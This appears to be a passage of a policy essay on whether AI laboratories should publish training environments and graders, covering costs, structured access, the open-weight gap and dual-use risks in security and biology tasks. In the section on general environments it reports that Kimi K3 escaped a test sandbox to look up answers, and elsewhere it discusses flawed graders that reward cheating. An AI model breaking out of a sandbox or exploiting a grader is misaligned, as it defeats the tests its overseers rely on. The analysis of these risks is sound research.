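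The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision substantive because it meant that Musk had held back his claims until he could use them against a competitor. Musk called it a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*). The jurors did not decide on the defence that Musk had undermined his own case by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, which is described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

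The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had bound itself to publish, whether Musk's "Yup" released it from any such duty, or whether publishing less was right, and no other court has decided these questions. The law professors Murray and Andhov call the verdict a statement about timing and add that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofits.

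The case shows how little protection a founding promise gives. Under the rules the judge applied, only a trustee, a donor, a public official such as the state attorney general, or someone else with a special interest can sue over a charitable trust. The programmers and researchers meant to benefit from OpenAI's openness probably could not have sued. Even a donor has to notice the breach in time to sue, which is difficult if a laboratory closes one project after another over several years. A free software licence such as Gym's gives more protection, because users keep the rights it grants without having to sue.

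### Staged release and review before publication

A laboratory can release some things and not others in several ways. In 2019, OpenAI used one of the best known, releasing a model in stages. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) recount in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2, a system that writes text, for "malicious purposes". OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model in February, followed by two versions of intermediate size, and released the full model more than eight months after the first.

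Staged release protects against surprises. If people had started to flood websites with text from the small model, OpenAI could have stopped before it released the large one. The delay also gave other people time to build tools that detect machine-written text. But it meant that for most of 2019, outsiders could not test OpenAI's claims about its largest model, including the claim that it was dangerous.

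The protection also lasts only until somebody else builds the same thing. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size replication of GPT-2. OpenAI released the original in November, when holding it back could have prevented little.

A laboratory could release a training environment in the same way, starting with the software and some easy tasks and adding the hardest tasks and their graders later. However, it would learn less between stages than OpenAI did, because text from a language model turns up in public, while someone can train a model on a downloaded environment unobserved. The laboratory might see no misuse after six months and wrongly conclude that there had been none.

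Review before publication catches problems before anything is public. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about this kind of review, which they defined as a discussion of at least an hour that includes the lead and senior authors and can end in a real decision, such as leaving out part of the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted a form of review in 2020. It required authors to describe the likely effects of their work on society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers.

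Discussing a release for an hour takes little time compared with the months spent on a paper or an environment. The discussion protects mainly against thoughtlessness, such as when a team builds hacking tasks to measure its model without considering who else might train on them. It works less well against self-interest, because a company that reviews its own releases can withhold a tool for commercial reasons and cite safety. Outsiders cannot object if they don't know the tool exists. It would help them if the company published a list of what it had withheld and why, which would usually reveal little of technical value.

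### Structured access and hosted training

Under structured access, users don't receive a copy of the environment, so its owner can switch it off for everyone if it turns out to teach a dangerous skill. The owner can also give a university hospital access to a set of biology tasks while refusing an anonymous account. This protects against misuse by strangers and slows rivals down more than publication would, but it doesn't protect against misuse by the owner.

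Outsiders lose the ability to look inside. Suppose an auditor may send answers to a hidden grader and see the scores, but may not read its code. If the grader wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad answers, the chance that n bad answers all fail, as they should, is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If an auditor sends a grader 1,000 bad answers and all are rejected, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the grader accepts fewer than 0.3 per cent of bad answers. With only 100 tries, the limit is about 3 per cent. This kind of test would catch a grader that often makes mistakes, but not a subtle flaw. If the grader accepts one bad answer in 100,000, an auditor making 1,000 tries has a 99 per cent chance of missing the flaw. A model that makes a million bad attempts in training will hit it about ten times, and each time the training will reinforce the behaviour that exploits it. An auditor who can read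 the grader's code might find the flaw in an afternoon.

This calculation also assumes that the auditor's answers resemble the model's. Models find tricks that people would not think to try, so the real situation is probably worse than calculated. An owner could make up for some of this by letting a few trusted auditors read the code under a confidentiality agreement, while everyone else sees only the scores.

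Hosted training lets customers change a model that they cannot download. In December 2024 OpenAI announced such a service, reinforcement fine-tuning, for selected universities, research institutes and companies. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, and the service runs the reinforcement learning. The customer can then use the adjusted model, but OpenAI keeps the weights and the training code to itself.

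The owner of a hosted model can inspect a customer's tasks before training starts, test the adjusted model for dangerous skills, and refuse to run it. Somebody who downloads open weights can train away the model's refusal to help with weapons, and nobody can stop them. A customer of a hosted service would have to get past the owner's checks to do the same, though those checks depend on the owner's ability to recognise a harmful task.

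For a customer without many chips of its own, the service may be better than a free download of the training code, since the computing power comes with it. But the customer hands over its tasks and graders, which may be the most valuable things it has, to a company that could be a competitor, and gets back neither the weights nor the code. It can't check how the training worked, repeat it after the owner retires the model, or take the result to a cheaper supplier. A researcher who wants to study reinforcement learning itself can vary only the settings the owner exposes. Some other services train open-weight models, and their customers can usually take the trained model elsewhere, though the owner then loses most of its control.

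Structured access and hosted training both depend on the owner's goodwill. Users found this out when Anthropic's model was set to give some of them worse answers without telling them. A contract could require the owner to give reasons and notice before cutting off a researcher, but one company would still decide who may do which research, which is Konwinski's main complaint.

### What researchers thought in 2019

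Machine learning researchers drew distinctions of this kind before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

Each respondent saw three of seven kinds of research material and rated how openly researchers should share each one. A score of 5 meant that researchers must always share the material, 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to, and 3 meant that the field should encourage sharing. Between 143 and 174 people rated each kind.

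| Material | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Eighty-four per cent of respondents chose the strictest answer for the general description, but only 22 per cent did for the trained model. Respondents wanted researchers to explain what they had done, but were more willing to excuse them from sharing what others would need to repeat it. The survey did not cover training environments or graders. Because these are made of code and produce training data, respondents might have rated them around 3.6, which means that sharing is welcome but optional.

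These preferences don't closely follow Bostrom's reasoning. He worries about published science because ideas help rivals catch up, but ideas are what the respondents most wanted to share. Scientific custom probably explains their ranking better than any view about races between AI developers. Ratings also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave the trained model an average rating of 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those who had studied in North America, although each group had fewer than fifty people.

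Zhang and colleagues also asked 373 of the respondents whether research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Fifty-nine per cent agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat), and about a third disagreed. Academics made up 80 per cent of those who answered and 68 per cent of those who did not, so the figures may underrepresent the views of company researchers, who make most of the decisions about training environments. The responses are also seven years old, from a time when language models could do little more than write plausible text.

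Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review but no less keen on sharing.

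## Whether outsiders lack environments or computing power

Publishing environments spreads power only if outsiders can afford to train on them. Bostrom expected open algorithms to make developers compete on computing power instead, and open environments might do the same. The prices laboratories pay for environments and computing power offer a rough check, because they show which costs more.

### What 10,000 tasks cost

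In interviews that Barber and Denain had published by February 2026, sources mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The environment may be a separate expense, at about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the office messaging program Slack.

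Training on a task then takes computing power, which Barber and Denain put at about $2,400 per task. The figure comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that an attempt at a hard task would soon run to 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They priced these at $15 per million, which customers then paid to use xAI's model Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

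500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

They also assumed that a laboratory would use each task five times across its experiments and final runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The table applies these figures to 10,000 tasks and excludes any separate charge for the environments. The second column uses the estimate that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

| | Ordinary sale | Exclusive sale |
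|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $2–20 million | $8–100 million |
| Computing power to train on them | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $26–44 million | $32–124 million |

Free tasks would save an ordinary buyer between 8 and 45 per cent of the total. The expense would be negligible for OpenAI either way. Barber and Denain cite a projection that its research computing will cost around $19 billion in 2026, or $52 million a day. Prime Intellect could afford the expense with some strain. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), the company raised $130 million in July, bringing its total funding to more than $150 million. Konwinski's $100 million would pay for two or three such projects, and few university groups could afford one.

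The largest buyers' spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain repeat a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the prices they give, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and training on them at $2,400 each would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing expected this spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it below $500 million.

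Prices at the top of the market have risen since the interviews. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese news report on a talk by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of the best software tasks in five figures. It also puts the big laboratories' data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion, though those budgets may cover more than environments. At $10,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $100 million, about four times Mechanize's estimate for the computing.

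### What exclusivity changes

A small company can at least buy a task at the same price as a large one if the supplier sells it to everyone, but it has to pay somebody to build another if one laboratory buys the task exclusively. Some suppliers sell ready-made sets. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, for example, advertises coding and office environments from the people who build them for the leading laboratories.

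A supplier that sells tasks exclusively for four or five times the usual price earns as much as it would from four or five ordinary customers. It may not expect to find that many, because few laboratories have large budgets. If a foundation wanted to buy tasks and give them away, the supplier would probably want close to the exclusive price, or $8 million to $100 million for 10,000 tasks, because it couldn't easily sell them afterwards.

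Laboratories also care about who can see what they order. SemiAnalysis reports that Scale AI, a data contractor with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, worked for all the big laboratories. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several of them largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to know which data they most wanted. Barber and Denain heard a similar reason for building environments in-house, along with the wish to avoid suppliers' margins. A laboratory worried about revealing its priorities would have reason to keep an environment private even if it were cheap to copy.

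### The bill for a smaller model

Mechanize sells carefully built environments, so it benefits if laboratories believe that cheap tasks waste expensive computing. Its estimate also uses the retail price of computing, which is reasonable for a company that could otherwise sell that computing to customers, but an outsider who rents chips pays closer to cost. According to the SemiAnalysis talk, the laboratories' gross margin on such sales is over 85 per cent. If cost were 15 per cent of the price, the computing for 10,000 tasks would cost $3.6 million instead of $24 million, and free tasks would save between 36 and 85 per cent of the total.

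A real training run gives a much lower cost per task again. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained on public environments. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. A step took about 1,500 seconds on 480 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 200 chip-hours. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, a step costs about $600, or $2.30 per task. If each task were used five times, with 64 attempts each time, it would cost about $47, a fiftieth of the Mechanize estimate.

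INTELLECT-3 is much cheaper to run than a leading model, and many of its tasks were single mathematics or science questions that did not need hundreds of thousands of tokens. At this scale, even a $200 task would cost more than four times as much as the computing to train on it, though nobody would pay that much for an ordinary mathematics problem.

Free tasks therefore matter most to groups with small models. A public collection of tasks could let many more of these groups do research on reinforcement learning. It would not bring any of them near OpenAI, whose computing budget would still be thousands of times larger.

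Staff are a third constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A published task that has already been checked saves the recipient this work. Running the training takes different expertise. Another founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer training on worked solutions because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

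Senghaas and colleagues found that the chips generating attempts and the chips updating the model could calculate quite different probabilities from identical weights, which could crash a run several days in. They published their fix with the rest of the training code. A group with only the environments might have lost weeks to the problem.

### The Environments Hub

Each environment on Prime Intellect's public site, the Environments Hub, is a small software package with a set of tasks, a procedure for running attempts and a grader. Contributors can edit an environment without editing anyone's training code, and users can run the same package to test a model or to train one.

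The site had more than 500 environments by the time of the INTELLECT-3 report in December 2025, including some for theorem proving, law and tax. By spring 2026, Prime Intellect counted over 1,000. These figures show that people contribute environments, but not how many others train on them. The company paid for some of the contributions.

In July 2026 Prime Intellect put 23 public collections of training tasks behind one interface. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* gives the total as about 365,000 tasks: 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 that involve typing commands into a terminal. Universities and companies such as ByteDance and Huawei had built most of them. Training on all the tasks would cost $876 million, at $2,400 per task. An outsider is therefore likely to run out of computing power long before running out of tasks, at least in these three fields.

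The total overstates the supply of good tasks. Prime Intellect's filtered version of SWE-rebench V2, for example, keeps only 6,275 of the original 32,079 tasks. The three fields also leave out office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which Barber and Denain identify as one of the fastest-growing parts of the private market.

According to Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), the public collections also offered little for agents that must choose among thousands of tools. To help fill this gap, the company released its own environment, in which one AI agent invents new tasks as training goes on. If this works well, anyone with enough computing power will be able to generate new tasks. Published environments would then be less scarce, but the groups with the most chips could produce the most tasks.

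### Models trained on public environments

INTELLECT-3 is the largest test so far of what the Hub's environments can do. To make it, Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published, using 512 H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. Z.ai had trained its own model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base, so the two companies' training can be compared, although there are no scores for the base itself.

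| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

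INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version, GLM-4.5-Air, on all six tests, by 1.1 to 8 points. But before any reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect had trained INTELLECT-3 on about six million worked examples, many with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The lead could come from those examples, from the environments or from how the team combined them.

INTELLECT-3 scored well above R1 in mathematics and programming, so imitation may not fully explain its performance. But Z.ai's version also beat R1 in mathematics, so some of the lead may come from the base model. The scores that Senghaas and colleagues recorded during reinforcement learning are better evidence. They generally rose and had not levelled off when the run ended, so the model evidently learned something from the environments, though it is hard to say how much of its final lead came from them.

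The team had used only a small part of what was on the Hub. It expected considerable further gains just from training longer in the same environments, and said a broader mix of environments was another way to improve the model. At that point, computing power limited the model at least as much as any lack of tasks did.

A smaller run by Prime Intellect gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. The company trained GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE, a public set of Python repair tasks, for two days on six machines. The labels on its chart suggest that the share of test tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 40 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. With eight H200 chips in each machine at $3 an hour per chip, the run would have cost about $7,000. Buying the 17,202 tasks in the cleaned set would cost $3.4 million even at $200 each. Automatically collected tasks might not sell for that much,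 and two days of training may not have used them all, but someone with $7,000 to spend on chips could not have commissioned a comparable collection.

*PRIME* (2026), a study unrelated to the company, measures the effect of the grader alone. It compares average benchmark scores for the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with different graders. The model scored 24.8 per cent before this training, 40.7 after training with a specialised grader called CompassVerifier-32B, 42.2 with a small general model as grader, and 47.1 with GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of grader therefore accounted for up to 6.4 points of a 22.3-point gain. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI, so outsiders can use the best of these graders for free if they have the chips to run it.

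Training methods can matter even more. The DAPO team's changes to the standard method raised a model's score on a mathematics competition by 20 points. More computing power helps too. Epoch AI discusses a chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model, in which a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the score on the same kind of competition from around 33 to 66 per cent, or about five points for every doubling. These comparisons show that tasks, graders, methods and chips all contribute, but not which of them outsiders lack most, because none compares public environments with private ones.

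### Who owns the chips and platforms

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that openness does not change who controls AI. They looked at everything needed to build and run a large AI system, and found that even the most open projects had to pay for computing power, usually leased from large technology companies. Published code and data let outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it, but do not give them the means to build another from scratch or offer it to millions of users.

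Widder and colleagues also think openness can strengthen the companies that practise it. A company whose tools become standard can shape how others work, and it benefits from improvements that outsiders make for free. They began their study after noticing that some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the large technology companies that openness was supposed to challenge.

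Training environments fit this description well. If a large laboratory persuades thousands of programmers to write environments in its format, it can train on all of those environments at a scale the programmers cannot match. Even the Environments Hub belongs to a company that sells computing power, Prime Intellect. Palazzolo reports in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* that investors valued the company at $1 billion in July 2026. The investors included the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, which all sell AI hardware. Prime Intellect told Silicon Valley Daily that it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue.

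The tasks on the Hub are free, but the easiest way to use them is to pay Prime Intellect. The company keeps about 135,000 ready-made container images for software tasks in its own registry, next to the machines it rents out. A user who downloaded the images from Docker Hub, the usual public site, would soon hit its download limits when running a thousand attempts at once.

Prime Intellect still has much less hold over its users than a company that keeps its environments secret. The packages are open source, so a competitor could copy them, as volunteers did with Gym. Storing and serving the images would be expensive, but the competitor would not need anyone's permission to do it.

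The objection about computing power is harder to answer. An outsider can now avoid much of the cost of building a model from scratch by starting from published weights, as Prime Intellect did, but it then depends on a company like Z.ai to keep publishing them. Governments can also supply chips. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

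Widder and colleagues agree that a level playing field would require open AI, but argue that openness could not create one by itself. If a government gave a university a large cluster of chips, the university would still need tasks to train models on. Published environments would make that public money go further, because without them the university might have to buy tasks from the same suppliers as the biggest laboratories. The objection is strongest against people who expect a public collection of environments to break up the industry even if the same companies still own the chips.

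### The gap between open-weight and closed models

If private environments gave closed laboratories a decisive advantage, one might expect models with published weights to fall far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of capabilities.

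Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

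The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they had not released.

Even an exact figure for the gap would not isolate the effect of environments, because some open-weight models, such as Reflection's Beam, were trained in private environments. A narrow gap might therefore mean that environments matter little, or that the companies behind open-weight models have good private ones. If the gap is wide, the cause might be a lack of environments, but it might also be a shortage of chips or customers. Customers could matter because, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests,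 closed laboratories may be able to train directly on feedback from their users.

A laboratory could learn more by training two copies of the same base model for the same number of chip-hours, one in public environments and the other in its private ones, then testing both on tasks from neither collection. At INTELLECT-3's scale and $3 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $4.5 million, less than OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in one morning.

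## Whether public environments make dangerous skills easier to train

Public training environments help anyone with the chips to use them, including people who want to break into computers or make weapons. How much an environment helps them depends on what a model learns from it and what they could have done without it. A careless developer may also cause harm with an environment that is of no use to a malicious one.

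### General environments

A public video game environment adds almost no risk, since the agents of 2016 could hardly carry a skill from one game to the next. A model trained on a copy of an office program learns to read messages, fill in forms and keep track of a long job. Fraudsters could use those skills, but commercial models already have them, so a public copy adds little risk.

Long office and coding tasks are more of a concern when the developer is careless, because training on them produces agents that work for hours unsupervised and have learned to maximize a score. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a sandbox, the sealed-off computer where it was taking a test, to find the answers online.

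Ordinary coding is the hardest skill to classify as safe or dangerous, because a model that can navigate a large program, run it and work out why it fails has much of what it needs to find a security flaw.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives some idea of how much hacking skill comes from security material rather than other training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave K3 far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, and the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's explanation that some of the skill came from security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and some from security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Moonshot removed both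 before the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
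| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Ordinary coding tasks probably explain the rest, though Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and the extra training changed a good deal besides coding.

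K3 had been weak at this kind of work. British and American government institutes tested it together in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat the open-weight model GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, may explain the gap. A model can evidently be good at many things and still poor at hacking, but K3's successor became good at hacking with enough further training, most of it on other subjects.

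If that is right, keeping security environments private would hold back only part of the skill. To hold back the rest, a laboratory would have to withhold ordinary coding environments, which are among the most useful to everyone else and make up more than half of the 365,000 public tasks that Prime Intellect counted.

Moonshot removed text and tasks together, so nobody can tell from its figures how much the training environments contributed. The version with the security material also scored near the top of the test's range, where there is little room for a difference to show. Because Moonshot published the weights, anyone can train the model further, but the figures don't cover whether a public set of security tasks would easily restore the 9.5 points.

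Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count, the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points, and the released version falls 4.7 points short of it. The company also points out that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. If every lab kept its open models three months behind the closed ones, hacking skill would still spread, only later, and if the closed models keep improving, the open ones may improve just as fast.

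### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. One publication can help both, but attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to apply it. The same is true of defenders, whose gain also depends on how many more people start looking for a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how easily it can spread.

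The attackers who gain most from published knowledge are capable enough to use it but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for training. By the same reasoning, an environment should mostly help groups that have chips and engineers but could not have written the tasks themselves. It should help less with a large state's intelligence agency, which can write its own tasks, or a lone criminal, who cannot train a big model. At the earlier estimates of $47 to $2,400 per task, training on 1,000 tasks would cost $47,000 to $2.4 million, which a rich criminal gang could afford. If the gang then published its weights, the lone criminal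 would have the skill too.

The case for publication is stronger for software flaws than for locks or nuclear engineering. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix reaches most computers automatically. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. The case is weakest for nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

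Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had too readily borrowed the rule for disclosing software flaws. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which a software update can't fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of openness, so a laboratory could accept this conclusion and still decide to publish.

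Their framework mainly concerns deliberate attacks, but they suggest that it also applies to careless use. Carelessness calls for a different remedy, because the fault lies in the technology and its maker can fix it before release. For a training environment, that would mean fixing a grader that rewards cheating, which would protect a careless developer but would not stop a malicious one.

### Xiaomi's security tasks

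In October 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi published about 7,000 training tasks along with their graders. The set, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), has roughly 3,000 tasks in software engineering, 2,000 in web development, 1,000 in office work and 1,000 in computer security. In a security task, the model gets a program and a description of a known bug and must find an input that triggers it. The grader uses a fixed rule to check whether the program crashed in the right way and place.

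Attackers could already have obtained most of what Xiaomi released. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs and has records of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and an earlier benchmark called CyberGym has 1,507 tasks of a similar type. Xiaomi mostly added quality control. It found that CyberGym's grader could reject correct answers and that some task descriptions were vague or wrong, and it wrote a more reliable check, which makes training more effective for anyone who uses it. Xiaomi also published its training software and a small model already trained on MiMo's own work, about a seventh of it on security, so a newcomer needs less money and expertise.

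After triggering a bug, the next step towards an attack is using it to take control of the machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this with known bugs. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's browser engine and the Linux kernel. In May 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157 tasks, with a two-hour limit on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 completed four. Switching on standard defences cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

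*ExploitGym* also takes a mixed approach to access. Its authors, who include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ran the main experiments under programmes that give approved users models with the safeguards off. Few outsiders could have repeated the tests under the same conditions. The paper lists three defensive uses of the skill: judging how serious a flaw is, deciding what to fix first and checking that a protection works.

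Defenders can use Xiaomi's tasks in much the same way, and software is the field where remedies spread fastest. But releasing a training environment is only partly like publishing a flaw. When a researcher publishes a flaw, the maker fixes it, and the publication soon stops being useful to attackers. A training environment teaches models a skill that may work on flaws nobody has found yet, and no software update can remove that skill. Defenders stay ahead only if they run models trained this way on their own code first and keep doing so. A large software company can manage that, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't.

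On balance, the release looks defensible because the raw material was already available and the skill is only a first step. Xiaomi's own aims are to give researchers a fair and reproducible baseline and to advance work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Someone who fears a race between developers may find the second aim more worrying than the thousand security tasks.

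### Gains from other public security environments

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how training in a public environment affects a model's hacking skill. The environment contains 658 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a planted weakness to find hidden text. The puzzles came from pwn.college, a teaching archive developed by Arizona State University and used by people in 145 countries.

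Zhuo and colleagues, some of them at Amazon's AI laboratory, had open-weight models attempt the puzzles, kept 486 recordings of successful attempts and trained Qwen models of three sizes to imitate them. They compared the results with those of Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that had trained the same models on 9,464 recordings invented without running any puzzles. The scores are averages over three sets of test puzzles.

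| Size of model (parameters) | Before training | CTF-Dojo (486 recordings) | Cyber-Zero (9,464 recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training on the puzzles clearly helped. Cyber-Zero's models, trained without an environment, did slightly better than those trained in one, so the environment's advantage was that training needed only about a twentieth as many recordings.

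*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on code-breaking puzzles of 50 types, generated by a program. After training, the agent's chance of solving an unfamiliar puzzle at least once in eight tries rose from 35 to 88 per cent. The researchers published the puzzles and the training code. The figure probably overstates the practical gain, because an agent that has practised on generated puzzles may do much less well against a real system.

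Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in an ethics statement that people could misuse their work and that it lowers the technical barrier to training a hacking agent. They published the code anyway, arguing that such skills will soon be widely available and that open research with "thoughtful safeguards" is needed for these tools to strengthen defence. Their own release helps make the skills widely available, which weakens the first argument.

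The pipeline that builds the environments is also public. An expert can take an hour to set up one puzzle, so setting up 658 by hand might take sixteen working weeks, while the pipeline takes about half a second per puzzle. Once such a tool is public, withholding a finished environment of the same kind provides very little protection, because others can quickly generate their own.

Some environments meant to train defenders also produce trained attackers. In *NetForge RL* (2026), three agents guard a simulated company network against a fourth, which gets better at breaking in by playing against them. The release includes a statement on responsible use. These agents may not be much use outside the simulation yet. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that nobody uses agents from CybORG, a popular environment of this kind, in real operations. *Building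 Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways to connect such simulations more closely to real networks, which would make the defenders more useful and perhaps the attackers as well.

Examples of outright withholding are easier to find for models than for environments. Moonshot never released the version that scored 90.5 per cent. In 2019 the University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, published its code and data, but for several months shared the weights of its larger versions only with researchers who requested them by email. Developers also withhold tasks, but they do so to keep a test valid rather than to prevent danger.

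### A biology task set

Suppose a laboratory has written a thousand tasks in which a model plans experiments on viruses, with a grader for each plan. Professional biologists are best able to write such tasks, and very few of them would misuse the tasks. Likely attackers know much less, so publishing the tasks would help them more than publishing another set of software bugs would.

The graders add to this risk. A coding grader can run the program, but nobody can carry out a laboratory experiment for each of a million attempts, so experts would have to write down what a good plan contains. The graders and reference answers would therefore hold the knowledge that an attacker lacks. A model trained on them still wouldn't supply a laboratory, materials or hands-on practice, but this would limit a trained biologist with bad intentions much less than a beginner.

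Defenders would gain something, since vaccine researchers also plan experiments. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, and even a good vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update. Similarly, a model that plans chemical reactions could help a drug company or a poisoner, and governments can control the sale of only some ingredients.

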